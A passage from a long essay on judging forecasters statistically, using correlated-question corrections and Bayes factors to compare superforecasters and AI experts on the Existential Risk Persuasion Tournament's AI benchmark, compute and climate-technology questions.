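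*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can reward the wrong forecaster. In its example, the toss of a hidden fair coin decides whether every coin in a later series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of landing heads. A sound forecaster, who doesn't know which, gives heads a 50% chance on every toss. Two others gamble on the hidden coin, one always saying two-thirds and the other always one-third. The gambler who guesses right has an expected log score of −0.64 per toss, the sound forecaster gets −0.69 and the other gambler −0.87. Averaged over both possibilities, each gambler gets about −0.75, so the sound forecaster does best on average, but in any one long contest she almost certainly finishes second to the gambler who guessed right.

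The correlation between tosses in this example is only about 0.11. More tosses make it clearer which gambler won, but they give no further evidence about which one had better reason to bet as he did. Paleka and colleagues give the 2024 US presidential election as a real-world case, which affected many questions about 2025. A forecaster who treated one winner as certain had a better chance of topping a ranking than one who honestly allowed for both.

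A good forecaster should foresee the big surprise, so a group that gave fast progress more weight deserves credit for it. How much credit depends on how far apart the groups' forecasts were. If one group had given fast progress a 50% chance and the other 1%, the Bayes factor would be 50, and that single event would be strong evidence, even though an effective sample size near one means luck can't be averaged out.

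Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Both the forecast dates and the outcome dates have to differ between periods, so that the result of any one election is unknown in only one period.

### Statistical remedies

The usual remedy is to compute clustered standard errors. An analyst groups questions that share a source into one cluster and measures how much results vary across clusters instead of across questions. This allows for any pattern of correlation inside a cluster, but it needs a fair number of clusters.

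Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested what happens with only a few clusters. He used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and repeatedly drew 40 tasks from a limited number of projects. For each draw, he calculated a 95% interval for an AI system's overall score by resampling whole projects, which is another way of allowing for clusters. These intervals should contain the true score 95% of the time, but they did so 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With one project, every resample is identical, so the method finds no variation between projects. Qiu notes that corrections for small numbers of clusters help somewhat but still depend on the clusters in the sample.

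Four questions that all depend on progress in language models form one cluster. An analyst could split them into two clusters, mathematics and general knowledge, and calculate a standard error from those. But this would assume that the surprise in one cluster was independent of the surprise in the other, which is in doubt.

Weighting the questions is simpler. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) has 3,171 forecasting questions from 39 papers. It averages the squared errors within each paper and gives every paper equal weight, so a paper with hundreds of results doesn't dominate. In a tournament covering many subjects, similar weights would stop one AI surprise from deciding the overall ranking. They wouldn't help someone judge forecasters on AI alone, because if all the questions belong to one cluster, each gets the same weight as before.

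A third approach weakens the evidence in the Bayesian calculation by raising the likelihood, and therefore the Bayes factor, to a power below one. A natural choice for the power is the effective sample size divided by the number of questions. With four questions and r at 0.5, the power is 0.4, which reduces a Bayes factor of 81 to 5.8. The evidence then lowers confidence in the forecaster from 80% to 41%, compared with 51% in the explicit model of fast progress.

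The two answers differ because an effective sample size measures the spread of an average, and four rare events in a row are an extreme outcome. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which discusses safety tests built from templates, similarly describes putting an effective sample size into a likelihood as a "first-order heuristic". It prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the underlying rate varies between groups of questions. The power method at least moves the answer in the right direction, but it requires a value for r.

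### Estimating the correlation

With enough repeated contests, one can estimate r from how much the totals vary. Parshakov (2026) did this in *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs*, using 72,576 maps of professional Counter-Strike, a team shooting game in which the winners of one round can afford better weapons in the next. Half-time scores varied more than they would if rounds were independent, which implied a correlation of about 0.074. Fifteen rounds were therefore equivalent to 7.35 independent ones, and even a half with unlimited rounds would be equivalent to fewer than 14.

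Another method uses earlier results on the same test. Qiu used data from ten AI systems to predict how much the spread of other systems' scores would increase if the SWE-bench tasks were concentrated in fewer projects. His predictions were within 3% of the median when the tasks came from two or more projects. For forecasters, the equivalent would be many past sets of AI questions, each with its own surprise.

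Using a value of r from a different setting is risky. In Qiu's data, r was about 0.74 for mathematics problems generated from the same template but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same project. Kish and colleagues found values that differed by a factor of 100 between variables within a single survey.

Four questions can't establish whether a forecaster is reliable, because they sample the common surprise only once. Suppose AI reaches four milestones that a forecaster had put at 10% each. If her forecasts were sound and the questions were independent, the chance of this was 0.01%. If her forecasts were sound but fast progress linked the questions, it was 2.8%. If the questions were independent but each milestone really had a 60% chance, it was 13%. The results count heavily against the first explanation. Choosing between the other two depends mostly on how plausible each was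 beforehand, because high correlation and forecasts that were far too low can both produce four successes.

Qiu grouped a set of mathematics problems with no known common sources by subject and difficulty, and the design-effect formula still predicted the spread of scores fairly well, because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from one draw to the next. The formula fits whenever some grouping explains part of the variation, so we can't tell from a good fit why the results moved together. Similarly, if a forecaster's errors on AI are all in the same direction, we can't tell from that whether a surprise or her own bias caused them.

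For four questions, the exact value of r makes only a modest difference. They count as 2.1 independent questions if r is 0.3, and 1.1 if r is 0.9. The value matters more in a large tournament, where 100 questions count as about nine independent questions if r is 0.1 and only two if r is 0.5.

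## Tournament results: the AI questions of 2022

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The case against the superforecasters rests mainly on four of these questions, three about AI benchmarks and one about a mathematics contest. Two questions about the cost of computing add a little evidence.

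### The four questions

Participants forecast the best score any AI system would reach by 2024 on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. The problems in MATH come from school mathematics competitions, and a system has to work out each answer instead of picking it from a list. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, from high-school to postgraduate level. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Participants also forecast the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of the world's best school students try to solve six problems.

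The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how probable each group had thought the actual results were. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters':

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Bayes factor in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

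Any exact score has almost no probability, so each benchmark figure must cover a range of scores. Presumably, 9.3% was the chance superforecasters gave to a MATH score at least as high as the one AI reached, and 2.3% was the chance they gave to gold by 2025. Participants stated percentiles, such as the score they thought AI had a 5% chance of beating, so the probabilities would come from a curve through those points.

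If that's right, the superforecasters' benchmark forecasts were poor but not absurd. All three of their benchmark figures are above 5%, so the scores fell inside the ranges they gave a 90% chance, and only the Olympiad result fell outside. A calibrated forecaster who answers four independent questions has a 34% chance of getting at least one result outside her 90% ranges.

The MATH figure is a little puzzling. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 as 80% and their 95th percentile as 95%. The record at the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to the resolution of Barnett's Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). By the experts' own percentiles, a score that high had about a 5% chance, far less than 21.4%. The institute presumably took its score from an earlier date or applied stricter rules,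 either of which could make a large difference. In June 2023 the record was 69.6% under rules that barred calculators, and that August a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%.

### How few experts answered

"Domain experts" in the table means specialists in AI. Five or six of them gave forecasts on the compute questions, compared with 31 or 32 superforecasters (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). The organisers assigned the shorter-run questions at random, so the benchmark questions probably drew similar numbers.

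The median of six answers is halfway between the third and fourth highest, and one extra participant can move it a long way. If six people were a random sample of AI experts, the median for all AI experts would lie between their lowest and highest answers 97% of the time, but between their second-lowest and second-highest only 78% of the time. So a figure like 21.4% is a rough guide to what AI experts in general believed in 2022.

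The XPT's experts weren't a random sample either. A year earlier, Steinhardt had the impression from informal conversations that experts underestimated AI progress even more than professional forecasters did. He suspects that experts who bother to register a forecast are more likely to be right, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number and can earn a little money from it. The experts' lead in the XPT is therefore better evidence about experts who take forecasting seriously than about the opinions experts share at conferences.

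### Why the questions moved together

Much of the correlation between the benchmarks can be traced to Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google announced it at the end of June 2022, while participants were still making their first forecasts, and it raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50%. In that first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, only five points above Minerva's score.

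Steinhardt treats this as a sign of poor intuitions, but he also points out that the experts may have heard about Minerva before they submitted. Everyone could revise until October. The superforecasters did raise their MATH forecasts, but not by enough. The 9.3% presumably comes from the later round, because a forecaster whose 95th percentile was 55% would have given the actual score less than a 5% chance. One participant cited an earlier forecasting contest, organised by Steinhardt, in which everyone underestimated MATH, and wrote: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

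In June 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics held the record on MATH. Language models also produced the Olympiad result.

Part of this progress had already happened when the tournament closed. The research group Epoch AI dates GPT-4's training to August 2022, two months before the forecasts were final and seven months before OpenAI released the model. One XPT participant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result long before the public did. If others with inside knowledge answered anyway, their group would look better for reasons unrelated to judgment. There's no evidence that this happened, but with about six experts on a question, one such person could have affected the group's result.

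### The compute questions

The organisers also asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million, with a 90% range of $10 million to $70 million. In a second post, Hadshar gives a median of $60 million for experts of all kinds and compares both medians with Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI thought GPT-4 had cost roughly $50 million to train, so the superforecasters' median for 2024 was probably already too low when they gave it. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost about $61 million, which was still inside the superforecasters' range, but spending had more than a year left to grow.

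The experts started much higher but came down after discussion, while the superforecasters moved up a little. On this question, the arguments that persuaded people were mostly wrong, and the experts would have done better to ignore them. This is only one case, but it shows that debate doesn't necessarily improve a forecast.

A second question was about the lowest price of a billion calculations per second on a widely available chip. Hadshar converted the superforecasters' answers for 2024 into calculations per dollar. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of calculations per dollar was already above the top of the superforecasters' 90% range. The comparison is imperfect because participants had to forecast retail prices, and large companies pay less.

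The main cause of this error was that the question description linked to a Wikipedia article with old prices, and many participants based their forecasts on it. As a result, they predicted that chips in 2024 would be worse value than chips already on sale. One team wrote in its summary that "five out of eight team forecasters used faulty data", and that the difference in data fully explained why the forecasts for 2024 were so far apart.

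The spending forecast adds little to the four results in the table. Companies spent more on training largely because language models kept getting better, so this forecast depends on the same surprise. The price forecast is closer to independent, but it reveals carelessness about a fact that anyone could have looked up. The forecasters had dozens of questions to answer and evidently didn't check this one. This counts against their reliability on minor technical questions, but less against their extinction estimates, to which they gave far more attention over four months.

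### The reasons they gave

A forecaster's written reasons can help distinguish bad luck from bias, which her errors alone can't do. An argument that failed because of one unforeseeable event suggests bad luck, while one she applies everywhere suggests a habit that will mislead her again.

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its arguments. Forecasters who predicted low spending mostly took the current cost and added a modest amount. Teams wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that recent spending may have been about status. The most technical argument came from a DeepMind study of a model called Chinchilla. The study implied that text was running short and that models with more than about 100 billion parameters wouldn't have enough data to learn from. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger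 than Chinchilla. Those who forecast higher spending pointed to the wealth of the competing companies and the money AI would earn as it improved.

These were sensible arguments in 2022, and some of them failed because of facts that outsiders couldn't know, such as what GPT-4 had cost. But the expectation that fast trends will soon slow down appears on every compute question. The superforecasters' range for annual growth in training costs after 2024 was 6% to 11%, while Epoch AI's extrapolation of past growth gave 34% to 91%. On hardware, teams cited the end of Moore's law (the long-running trend toward denser chips) and a possible war over Taiwan. On a question about how fast the computing needed to train image-recognition systems was falling, one team wrote that such high growth rates "usually revert to the mean". The superforecasters' medians implied that it would halve every 1.6 years,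 about half the pace that Epoch AI estimated from historical data.

The forecasters' errors look at least partly like a habit of expecting fast trends to slow, rather than bad luck. The habit is defensible because many fast trends do slow, and someone who always extrapolated them would make large errors in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose model of AI timelines Hadshar compared with the XPT, forecast in 2020 that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest run so far was less than a tenth of that. Whether the habit is a fault depends on how often AI trends continue, and the XPT covers only one period in which they did.

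### How far the results favour the experts

The Bayes factors in the table compare the hypothesis that the experts' probabilities for these AI results were right with the hypothesis that the superforecasters' were. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the factors would give a combined factor of about 65. If the correlation between the questions is 0.5, they count as only 1.6 independent ones. A rough correction is to raise 65 to the power of 1.6/4, which reduces the combined factor to about 5. If the four count as a single question, the power is 1/4 and the factor is about 2.8.

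The choice matters a great deal to anyone who started out trusting the superforecasters:

| Treatment of the four results | Bayes factor | Confidence in the experts' figures, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent questions | 65 | 98% | 94% |
| 1.6 independent questions | 5.3 | 84% | 57% |
| One question | 2.8 | 74% | 41% |

Someone who started out favoring the superforecasters four to one should now strongly favor the other group if the questions were independent, but should still slightly favor the superforecasters if the questions amount to only one.

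An explicit model of the common surprise gives a Bayes factor near the bottom of this range. The model assumes both groups agreed that fast progress in language models would give the four results, in the order of the first table, chances of 46%, 61%, 90% and 21%, and that slow progress would give them chances of 5%, 1%, 12% and 0.2%. It also assumes the superforecasters thought fast progress had a 10% chance and the experts thought it had a 40% chance. These assumptions reproduce all eight probabilities in that table to within half a percentage point. The chance of all four results together is then 0.5% for the superforecasters and 2.1% for the experts, so the Bayes factor is 4.

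Other numbers would also fit, but any model of this kind gives a factor of at least 3.7, the factor from the Olympiad alone. So 2.8 is probably a little low, because it treats the evidence as one average question, and the Olympiad separated the groups more than the average question did. A factor of around 4 or 5 seems about right to me from the table, and it moves the person who started at 20% to between 50% and 57%.

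All these factors are illustrations calculated from group medians. The median forecasts on MATH and MMLU may come from different people, so their product may not match anyone's joint forecast. Medians of small probabilities are also noisy. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the experts' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 16% by 2070 but only 10% by 2100. The later figure can't be lower, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Since a group's numbers can be off by this much, the ratio of 8.6% to 2.3% is only rough.

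The probabilities may also skew the comparison. If each is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, the group with higher forecasts gets the higher probability whatever the score. Suppose two forecasters' predictions for a benchmark follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, one centred on 70% and the other on 80%. If the score is 75%, they did equally well, but the first gave a 31% chance to a score of at least 75% and the second gave 69%, so this method favours the second by 2.2 to 1. If the score is 88%, it favours the second by 5.9 to 1, although the correct ratio, that of the curves' heights at 88%, is only 3.7 to 1. The true factors for the three benchmarks could therefore be smaller than those in the table. Calculating them would require each group's whole curve.

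### How surprising the results were

The Bayes factors show which group came closer, but not how far off each one was. If the four questions were independent, the probability of all four results would be about 3 in 100,000 according to the superforecasters' forecasts and 2 in 1,000 according to the experts'. If Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the probability of all four would equal the probability of gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. These are upper limits however the questions are linked, because all four results together can't be more likely than the least likely one.

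Correlation between the questions makes the superforecasters' results up to about 700 times less surprising. But however strong the correlation, the superforecasters gave what happened at most a 1 in 43 chance.

The figure of 3 in 100,000 is misleading for another reason. If the benchmark figures are chances of scoring at least as high as the actual result, a sound forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Even four figures of 50% multiply to only 6%. A method devised by the statistician R. A. Fisher gives the chance that a product of such figures falls below a given level by luck. It fits these results only if the questions are treated as independent. On that assumption, a sound forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 0.8% of the time and as badly as the experts about 13% of the time. The experts' results are then unremarkable, while the superforecasters'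 are still hard to explain by luck. But the questions were correlated, which makes luck a more plausible explanation.

People also picked out these results after seeing them. The XPT had 38 resolved questions, and if each independently had a 2.3% chance of a surprise as large as the Olympiad result, the chance of at least one was 59%. This is a weaker defense of the superforecasters than the 59% suggests, because AI is an obvious subject to examine in a tournament about existential risk, and nobody had to search through 38 questions to find it. Still, the selection is a reason to give more weight to the pattern across the AI questions than to the 2.3%.

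### Questions that only fast progress can resolve

The three benchmark questions had a fixed date, so they would resolve regardless of how well AI did. The Olympiad question instead asked participants to forecast the year of the first gold medal, so it could resolve early only if AI progressed quickly. If no system had won gold, the question would have stayed open, and a summary of resolved questions would not have included it.

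This can make sound forecasters look too cautious. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent milestones a 5% chance of arriving within three years, and a rival gives each 20%. The first forecaster is right, and one milestone arrives. Someone who looks only at that milestone will favour the rival by 4 to 1, but someone who counts all 20 will favour the first forecaster by more than 6 to 1, because she gave a 95% chance that each of the other 19 wouldn't arrive and her rival gave 80%.

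The remedy is to choose a date in advance and score every such question at that date, counting "not yet" as a result. But when both groups thought an event unlikely, its not happening usually carries little weight. For example, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in the experts' favour, and if he doesn't, it will be about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour. The superforecasters would need about 26 results like the second to offset one like the first.

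Early resolution can't explain the whole pattern. It doesn't affect the benchmarks, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters again underestimated the pace of AI progress over the following years.

### Luck at the 2025 Olympiad

The Olympiad result depended partly on the choice of problems. Google and OpenAI each announced an experimental language model that had solved the same five problems out of six, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) assesses the problems' difficulty using ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. An Olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five problems were rated 25 or below and the sixth was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

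AI systems could already handle problems of this kind. In May 2025, Google reported that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 in the US national contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was on sale before the Olympiad, solved the hardest of the five easier problems when testers gave it several attempts, and came close on two others. No system found the right final answer to the sixth problem. If a second hard problem had replaced one of the five easier ones, both companies might well have missed gold.

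Epoch AI concludes from this that the medals were little evidence of new AI abilities. The superforecasters were forecasting a medal, and a lucky choice of problems can turn a near miss into one. But AI had the ability that won the medal before the contest began, much earlier than they expected. The effect of luck is also limited, because the score needed for gold depends on how well the students do and tends to be lower when the problems are harder. In 2024, Google's specialised system AlphaProof and a companion program solved four problems, one of them rated 40, and missed gold by one point. With slightly better luck, AI could have won gold earlier, making the superforecasters look even worse.

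Leaving out the Olympiad result would lower the Bayes factor in the experts' favour from 65 to 17 if the questions were independent, but only from 5.3 to 4.2 with a correlation of 0.5, and from 2.8 to 2.6 if the questions count as one. The Olympiad therefore matters little to the comparison between the two groups for someone who already allows for the common surprise. It matters more for absolute accuracy. Without it, the result the superforecasters thought least likely is the MMLU score, at 7.2%, and the upper limit their forecasts put on the chance of all the results occurring together rises from one in 43 to one in 14.

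## Comparisons across groups: relative and absolute accuracy

Both groups in the XPT thought the AI results of 2024 and 2025 were unlikely, and the superforecasters thought them less likely than the experts did. Both groups were therefore wrong in terms of absolute accuracy, or how close the forecasts came to the outcomes, but the experts had better relative accuracy because they were less wrong. These two findings support different conclusions about the extinction estimates.

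Relative accuracy affects how much weight each group's estimate should get. Someone who trusts both groups equally might average the experts' 3% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI with the other group's 0.38% and get 1.7%. If she comes to trust the experts four times as much as the other group, her average rises to 2.5%. However much more she trusts the experts, her average can't exceed 3%.

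Poor absolute accuracy is a reason to trust both estimates less and to rely more on other evidence, which may point above 3% or below 0.38%. This is true whether the forecasters were careless or AI is just hard to predict.

### The score on all 38 questions

The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Their answers come in dollars, tonnes, percentages and yes or no, so simply averaging the errors would not make sense. Standardised scores avoid this problem by using the spread of scores among forecasters as the unit. If scores follow a bell curve, a forecaster one standard deviation above the median did better than 84% of the others.

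On this scale, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A random member of the best group would beat a random member of the worst about 55% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters had almost the same accuracy as experts answering questions in their own fields.

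The Forecasting Research Institute calls this parity, but the tournament could have missed a real difference. With about 80 people in each of two groups, chance differences in who took part would give the gap a standard error of about 0.16. A measured gap of 0.18 standard deviations is therefore compatible with a true gap of up to about 0.5, which is the difference between the 50th and the 69th percentile. This calculation also treats the 38 questions as fixed, and a tournament with more or fewer questions about AI might have produced a different gap.

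The scores show large differences. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile. Some of that gap presumably reflects effort, since participants had months to research and discuss their answers.

### Two simple rules

The institute also scored two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One is to forecast no change, and the other is to extend the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule.

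This result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. If an event has a 3% chance and doesn't happen, a sound forecaster who said 3% gets a Brier score of 0.0009, while someone who said 0% gets a better score of 0. Over ten independent questions like this, the person who always says 0% wins if none of the events happens, which has a 74% chance. The XPT didn't have the hundreds of questions over which the sound forecaster would come out ahead.

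Always predicting that nothing will happen is a much weaker strategy in ordinary forecasting contests. According to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", as did 29% of 1,499 questions that an AI system wrote. When 30% of events happen, always answering 0% gives an average Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

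The no-change rule also shows that a forecaster can have a respectable overall score and still be very poor at forecasting AI. Anyone who followed the rule in 2022 would have forecast no change in AI's benchmark scores and been badly wrong. Yet over all 38 questions, the typical participant did no better than the rule.

Extending the trend is a more serious alternative because it allows for fast progress where progress is already fast. The superforecasters would have predicted the cost of training AI more accurately by extending the trend than by expecting it to flatten.

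### Typical members and group medians

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, or roughly from the 50th percentile to the 84th. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

The gain comes from errors that cancel. For the mean of a group's forecasts, the arithmetic is exact:

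average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the members' forecasts

Averaging removes the last term, which comes from disagreement within the group. Taking the median has a similar effect and is less sensitive to extreme answers, but neither method removes an error that the whole group shares.

Two groups can have equally accurate members but unequally accurate medians. Suppose the right answer is 50. In one group, half the members say 40 and half say 60, while in the other everyone says 60. Every member of both groups is off by 10, but the first group's median is exactly right and the second's is off by 10. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations is between individuals, whereas the figures of 0.38% and 3% are medians, so parity between typical members doesn't establish that the medians are equally accurate.

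Group size also affects how much luck moves a group's median. If individual forecasts follow a bell curve, the median of six people typically misses the median of everyone like them by about 0.46 standard deviations of the individual forecasts, compared with about 0.22 for 31 people. Roughly six AI specialists and 31 superforecasters answered the XPT's compute questions, so luck should affect the specialists' median about twice as much. A reader made a related complaint about the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, which compares a single AI model's forecasts with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That comparison gives the crowd an advantage unrelated to its members' skill.

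### The climate questions

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake from the one they made on AI. One question was about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, often called green hydrogen. Another was about direct air capture, in which machines remove carbon dioxide from the air. These are the medians and the results for 2024:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
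|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were closer than the experts on both hydrogen and direct air capture. They missed by $3 on hydrogen, and the experts missed by $4. On direct air capture, the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high, so even the closer forecast would have been useless to anyone planning a carbon-capture business.

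The climate results are evidence against both groups' absolute accuracy. They also rule out the simple explanation that the superforecasters expected too little of language models because they underestimate every new technology, since the group expected too much of hydrogen plants.

### Skill or a tendency to expect change

In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were closer on AI because it changed more than either group expected, and the superforecasters' were closer on climate technology because it changed less than either expected.

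When two groups always disagree in the same direction, which one is more accurate depends on whether the result falls above or below the midpoint between their forecasts. For hydrogen the midpoint was $4.00, and any higher price would have favoured the superforecasters. For direct air capture it was 0.46 million tonnes, and any smaller amount would have favoured them. The experts could have beaten the superforecasters on AI because they understood it better, or just as easily because they expect a lot of change in general and AI happened to change a lot.

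If the AI questions all depend on the same surprise, separating these explanations requires results from more fields rather than more AI questions. Suppose the groups are equally skilled, the experts expect more change, and each field is as likely to change more than the midpoint between the groups' forecasts as less. Then the groups are as likely to split two independent fields as one group is to win both. The chance of one group winning every field falls below 5% only when there are at least six independent fields. The XPT's AI and climate results amount to something like two fields, and each group won one.

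Some evidence suggests that the difference in outlook is general. Hadshar notes that superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts on most XPT questions, with the largest disagreements on AI. One team forecasting the date of advanced AI wrote that its members differed mainly in "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". The long view was that the idea of AI was about 75 years old and that many optimistic predictions had failed. Someone could make the same argument about almost any technology that has disappointed people before.

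It's less clear which group has the tendency. The same pool of superforecasters answered questions in every field, but the AI specialists and the climate specialists were different people, so specialists in unrelated subjects would have to share a habit of expecting change. This is plausible, because people who think direct air capture has no future probably don't go to work on it. But it may be simpler to say that superforecasters expect little change and that specialists tend to believe in their own subjects. The pattern also isn't fixed, since in some later forecasts the superforecasters expected faster AI progress than the specialists did.

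### Does only accuracy on AI matter?

One could reply that the price of hydrogen has nothing to do with AI risk, and that if the experts were more accurate on AI, we should trust them on AI regardless of how they did on other topics.

The reply is partly right, as a comparison of three hypotheses shows. On the first, the groups are equally skilled, and the experts have a 50% chance of winning in any field. On the second, the experts have better judgment everywhere and a 75% chance of winning in each field. On the third, they have a 75% chance on AI and 50% on climate. The experts won on AI and lost on climate, which had a 25% chance on the first hypothesis, 19% on the second and 37.5% on the third. Compared with equal skill, the results therefore count slightly against the experts being better in general and slightly in favour of their being better on AI alone, by a factor of 1.5. The support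 for that narrower claim comes only from the AI questions, because the climate result was equally likely on the first and third hypotheses.

The Bayes factor of about 4 from the AI results is larger because it measures something different, namely whose probabilities were closer to the truth. The experts deserve credit for being closer even if they would have been equally bullish about any technology. The reason for their success may not matter much for forecasting AI benchmarks over the next few years. It matters more for an extinction estimate, because a general tendency to expect dramatic change could raise that estimate without any special insight into AI.

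The reply also treats AI as one field, but it may be several. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated progress on computing power and the number of AI publications. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, a difference that chance could explain.

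Someone who expected more change than Metaculus did on all of these questions would have been more accurate than Metaculus on the benchmarks and less accurate on the publications. The XPT's AI evidence comes mostly from tests of what AI systems can do, where expecting rapid change worked best. The pattern for computing isn't consistent either, since XPT forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on it.

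AI was also hard to forecast in absolute terms. On Metaculus's version of the log score, a maximally vague forecast scores zero. Prieto found an average score of 0.70 for the AI questions when they closed, compared with 2.17 for all the platform's resolved questions about quantities. About 30% of the AI forecasts did no better than a maximally vague one. The AI questions may have been harder, but that would also be a reason to trust forecasts about AI less.

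On the XPT's longer-run AI questions, AI specialists gave nearly the same forecasts as the experts as a whole, who included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease. This suggests that knowledge of AI was not what set the experts apart from the superforecasters. Hadshar reports that the median date for a single AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test and several other tests of ability was 2046 for both the AI specialists and all experts, and 2060 for the superforecasters. When asked the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, AI specialists said 46%, all experts 45.5% and superforecasters 20.5%. For 2030, AI specialists gave a higher chance than all experts, 9% compared with 3%, but only five of them answered.

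A survey after the tournament, with more respondents, asked for the chance that by 2070 cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour completely, or would transform the world as profoundly. The median was 20% among the 23 AI specialists, 25% among the 59 experts of all kinds and 13% among the 78 superforecasters. The AI specialists were closer to the superforecasters than the experts as a whole were, which suggests that the experts' high expectations of AI came largely from something other than technical knowledge of it. These questions haven't resolved, so we don't yet know who is right.

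A general tendency to expect change doesn't explain everything. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most convinced of AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. If these participants were worried because they expect rapid change in everything, their short-range forecasts should have been extreme too. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The worried participants might reply that they expect the danger to arrive later. Either way, near-term questions can't easily test a disagreement that appears mainly in long-range forecasts.

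Judging people only on the relevant field can also favour the superforecasters. Whether AI causes human extinction depends both on what the technology can do and on how governments, companies and armies respond to it. Predicting those responses is closer to the geopolitical forecasting that earned the superforecasters their label.

### Who the experts were

The organisers classed 32 of the 80 experts as AI specialists and nine as climate specialists, but far fewer answered each question. Even on the date of advanced AI, Hadshar counts answers from only nine AI specialists and 32 to 34 superforecasters. The climate experts' medians come from at most nine specialists, and perhaps only a few.

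*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* pools experts of different kinds because so few AI specialists answered. About two-thirds of the pooled experts were either AI specialists or people who study existential risk in general. Pooling makes the median steadier, but the median no longer represents AI specialists alone. The pooled group forecast that spending on the largest AI training runs would grow by between 5.7% and 19.5% a year. The top of that range was well above the superforecasters' 11% but far below Epoch AI's extrapolation of past growth.

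A question about economic growth shows how much a small sample can matter. In the tournament, five AI specialists gave a median probability of 25% that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Among the 23 who answered the later survey, the median was 5%. The superforecasters' median only rose from 2.75% to 3%, although more than twice as many answered. The gap between the groups shrank from a factor of nine to less than two. The survey came later and offered no reward for accuracy, but that was true for the superforecasters as well. The AI specialists' survey answers were also as inconsistent as those of the experts as a whole, with a median of 15% for such growth by 2070, higher than their 5% for the longer period to 2100. Their median therefore depended on both who answered and how the organisers asked the question.

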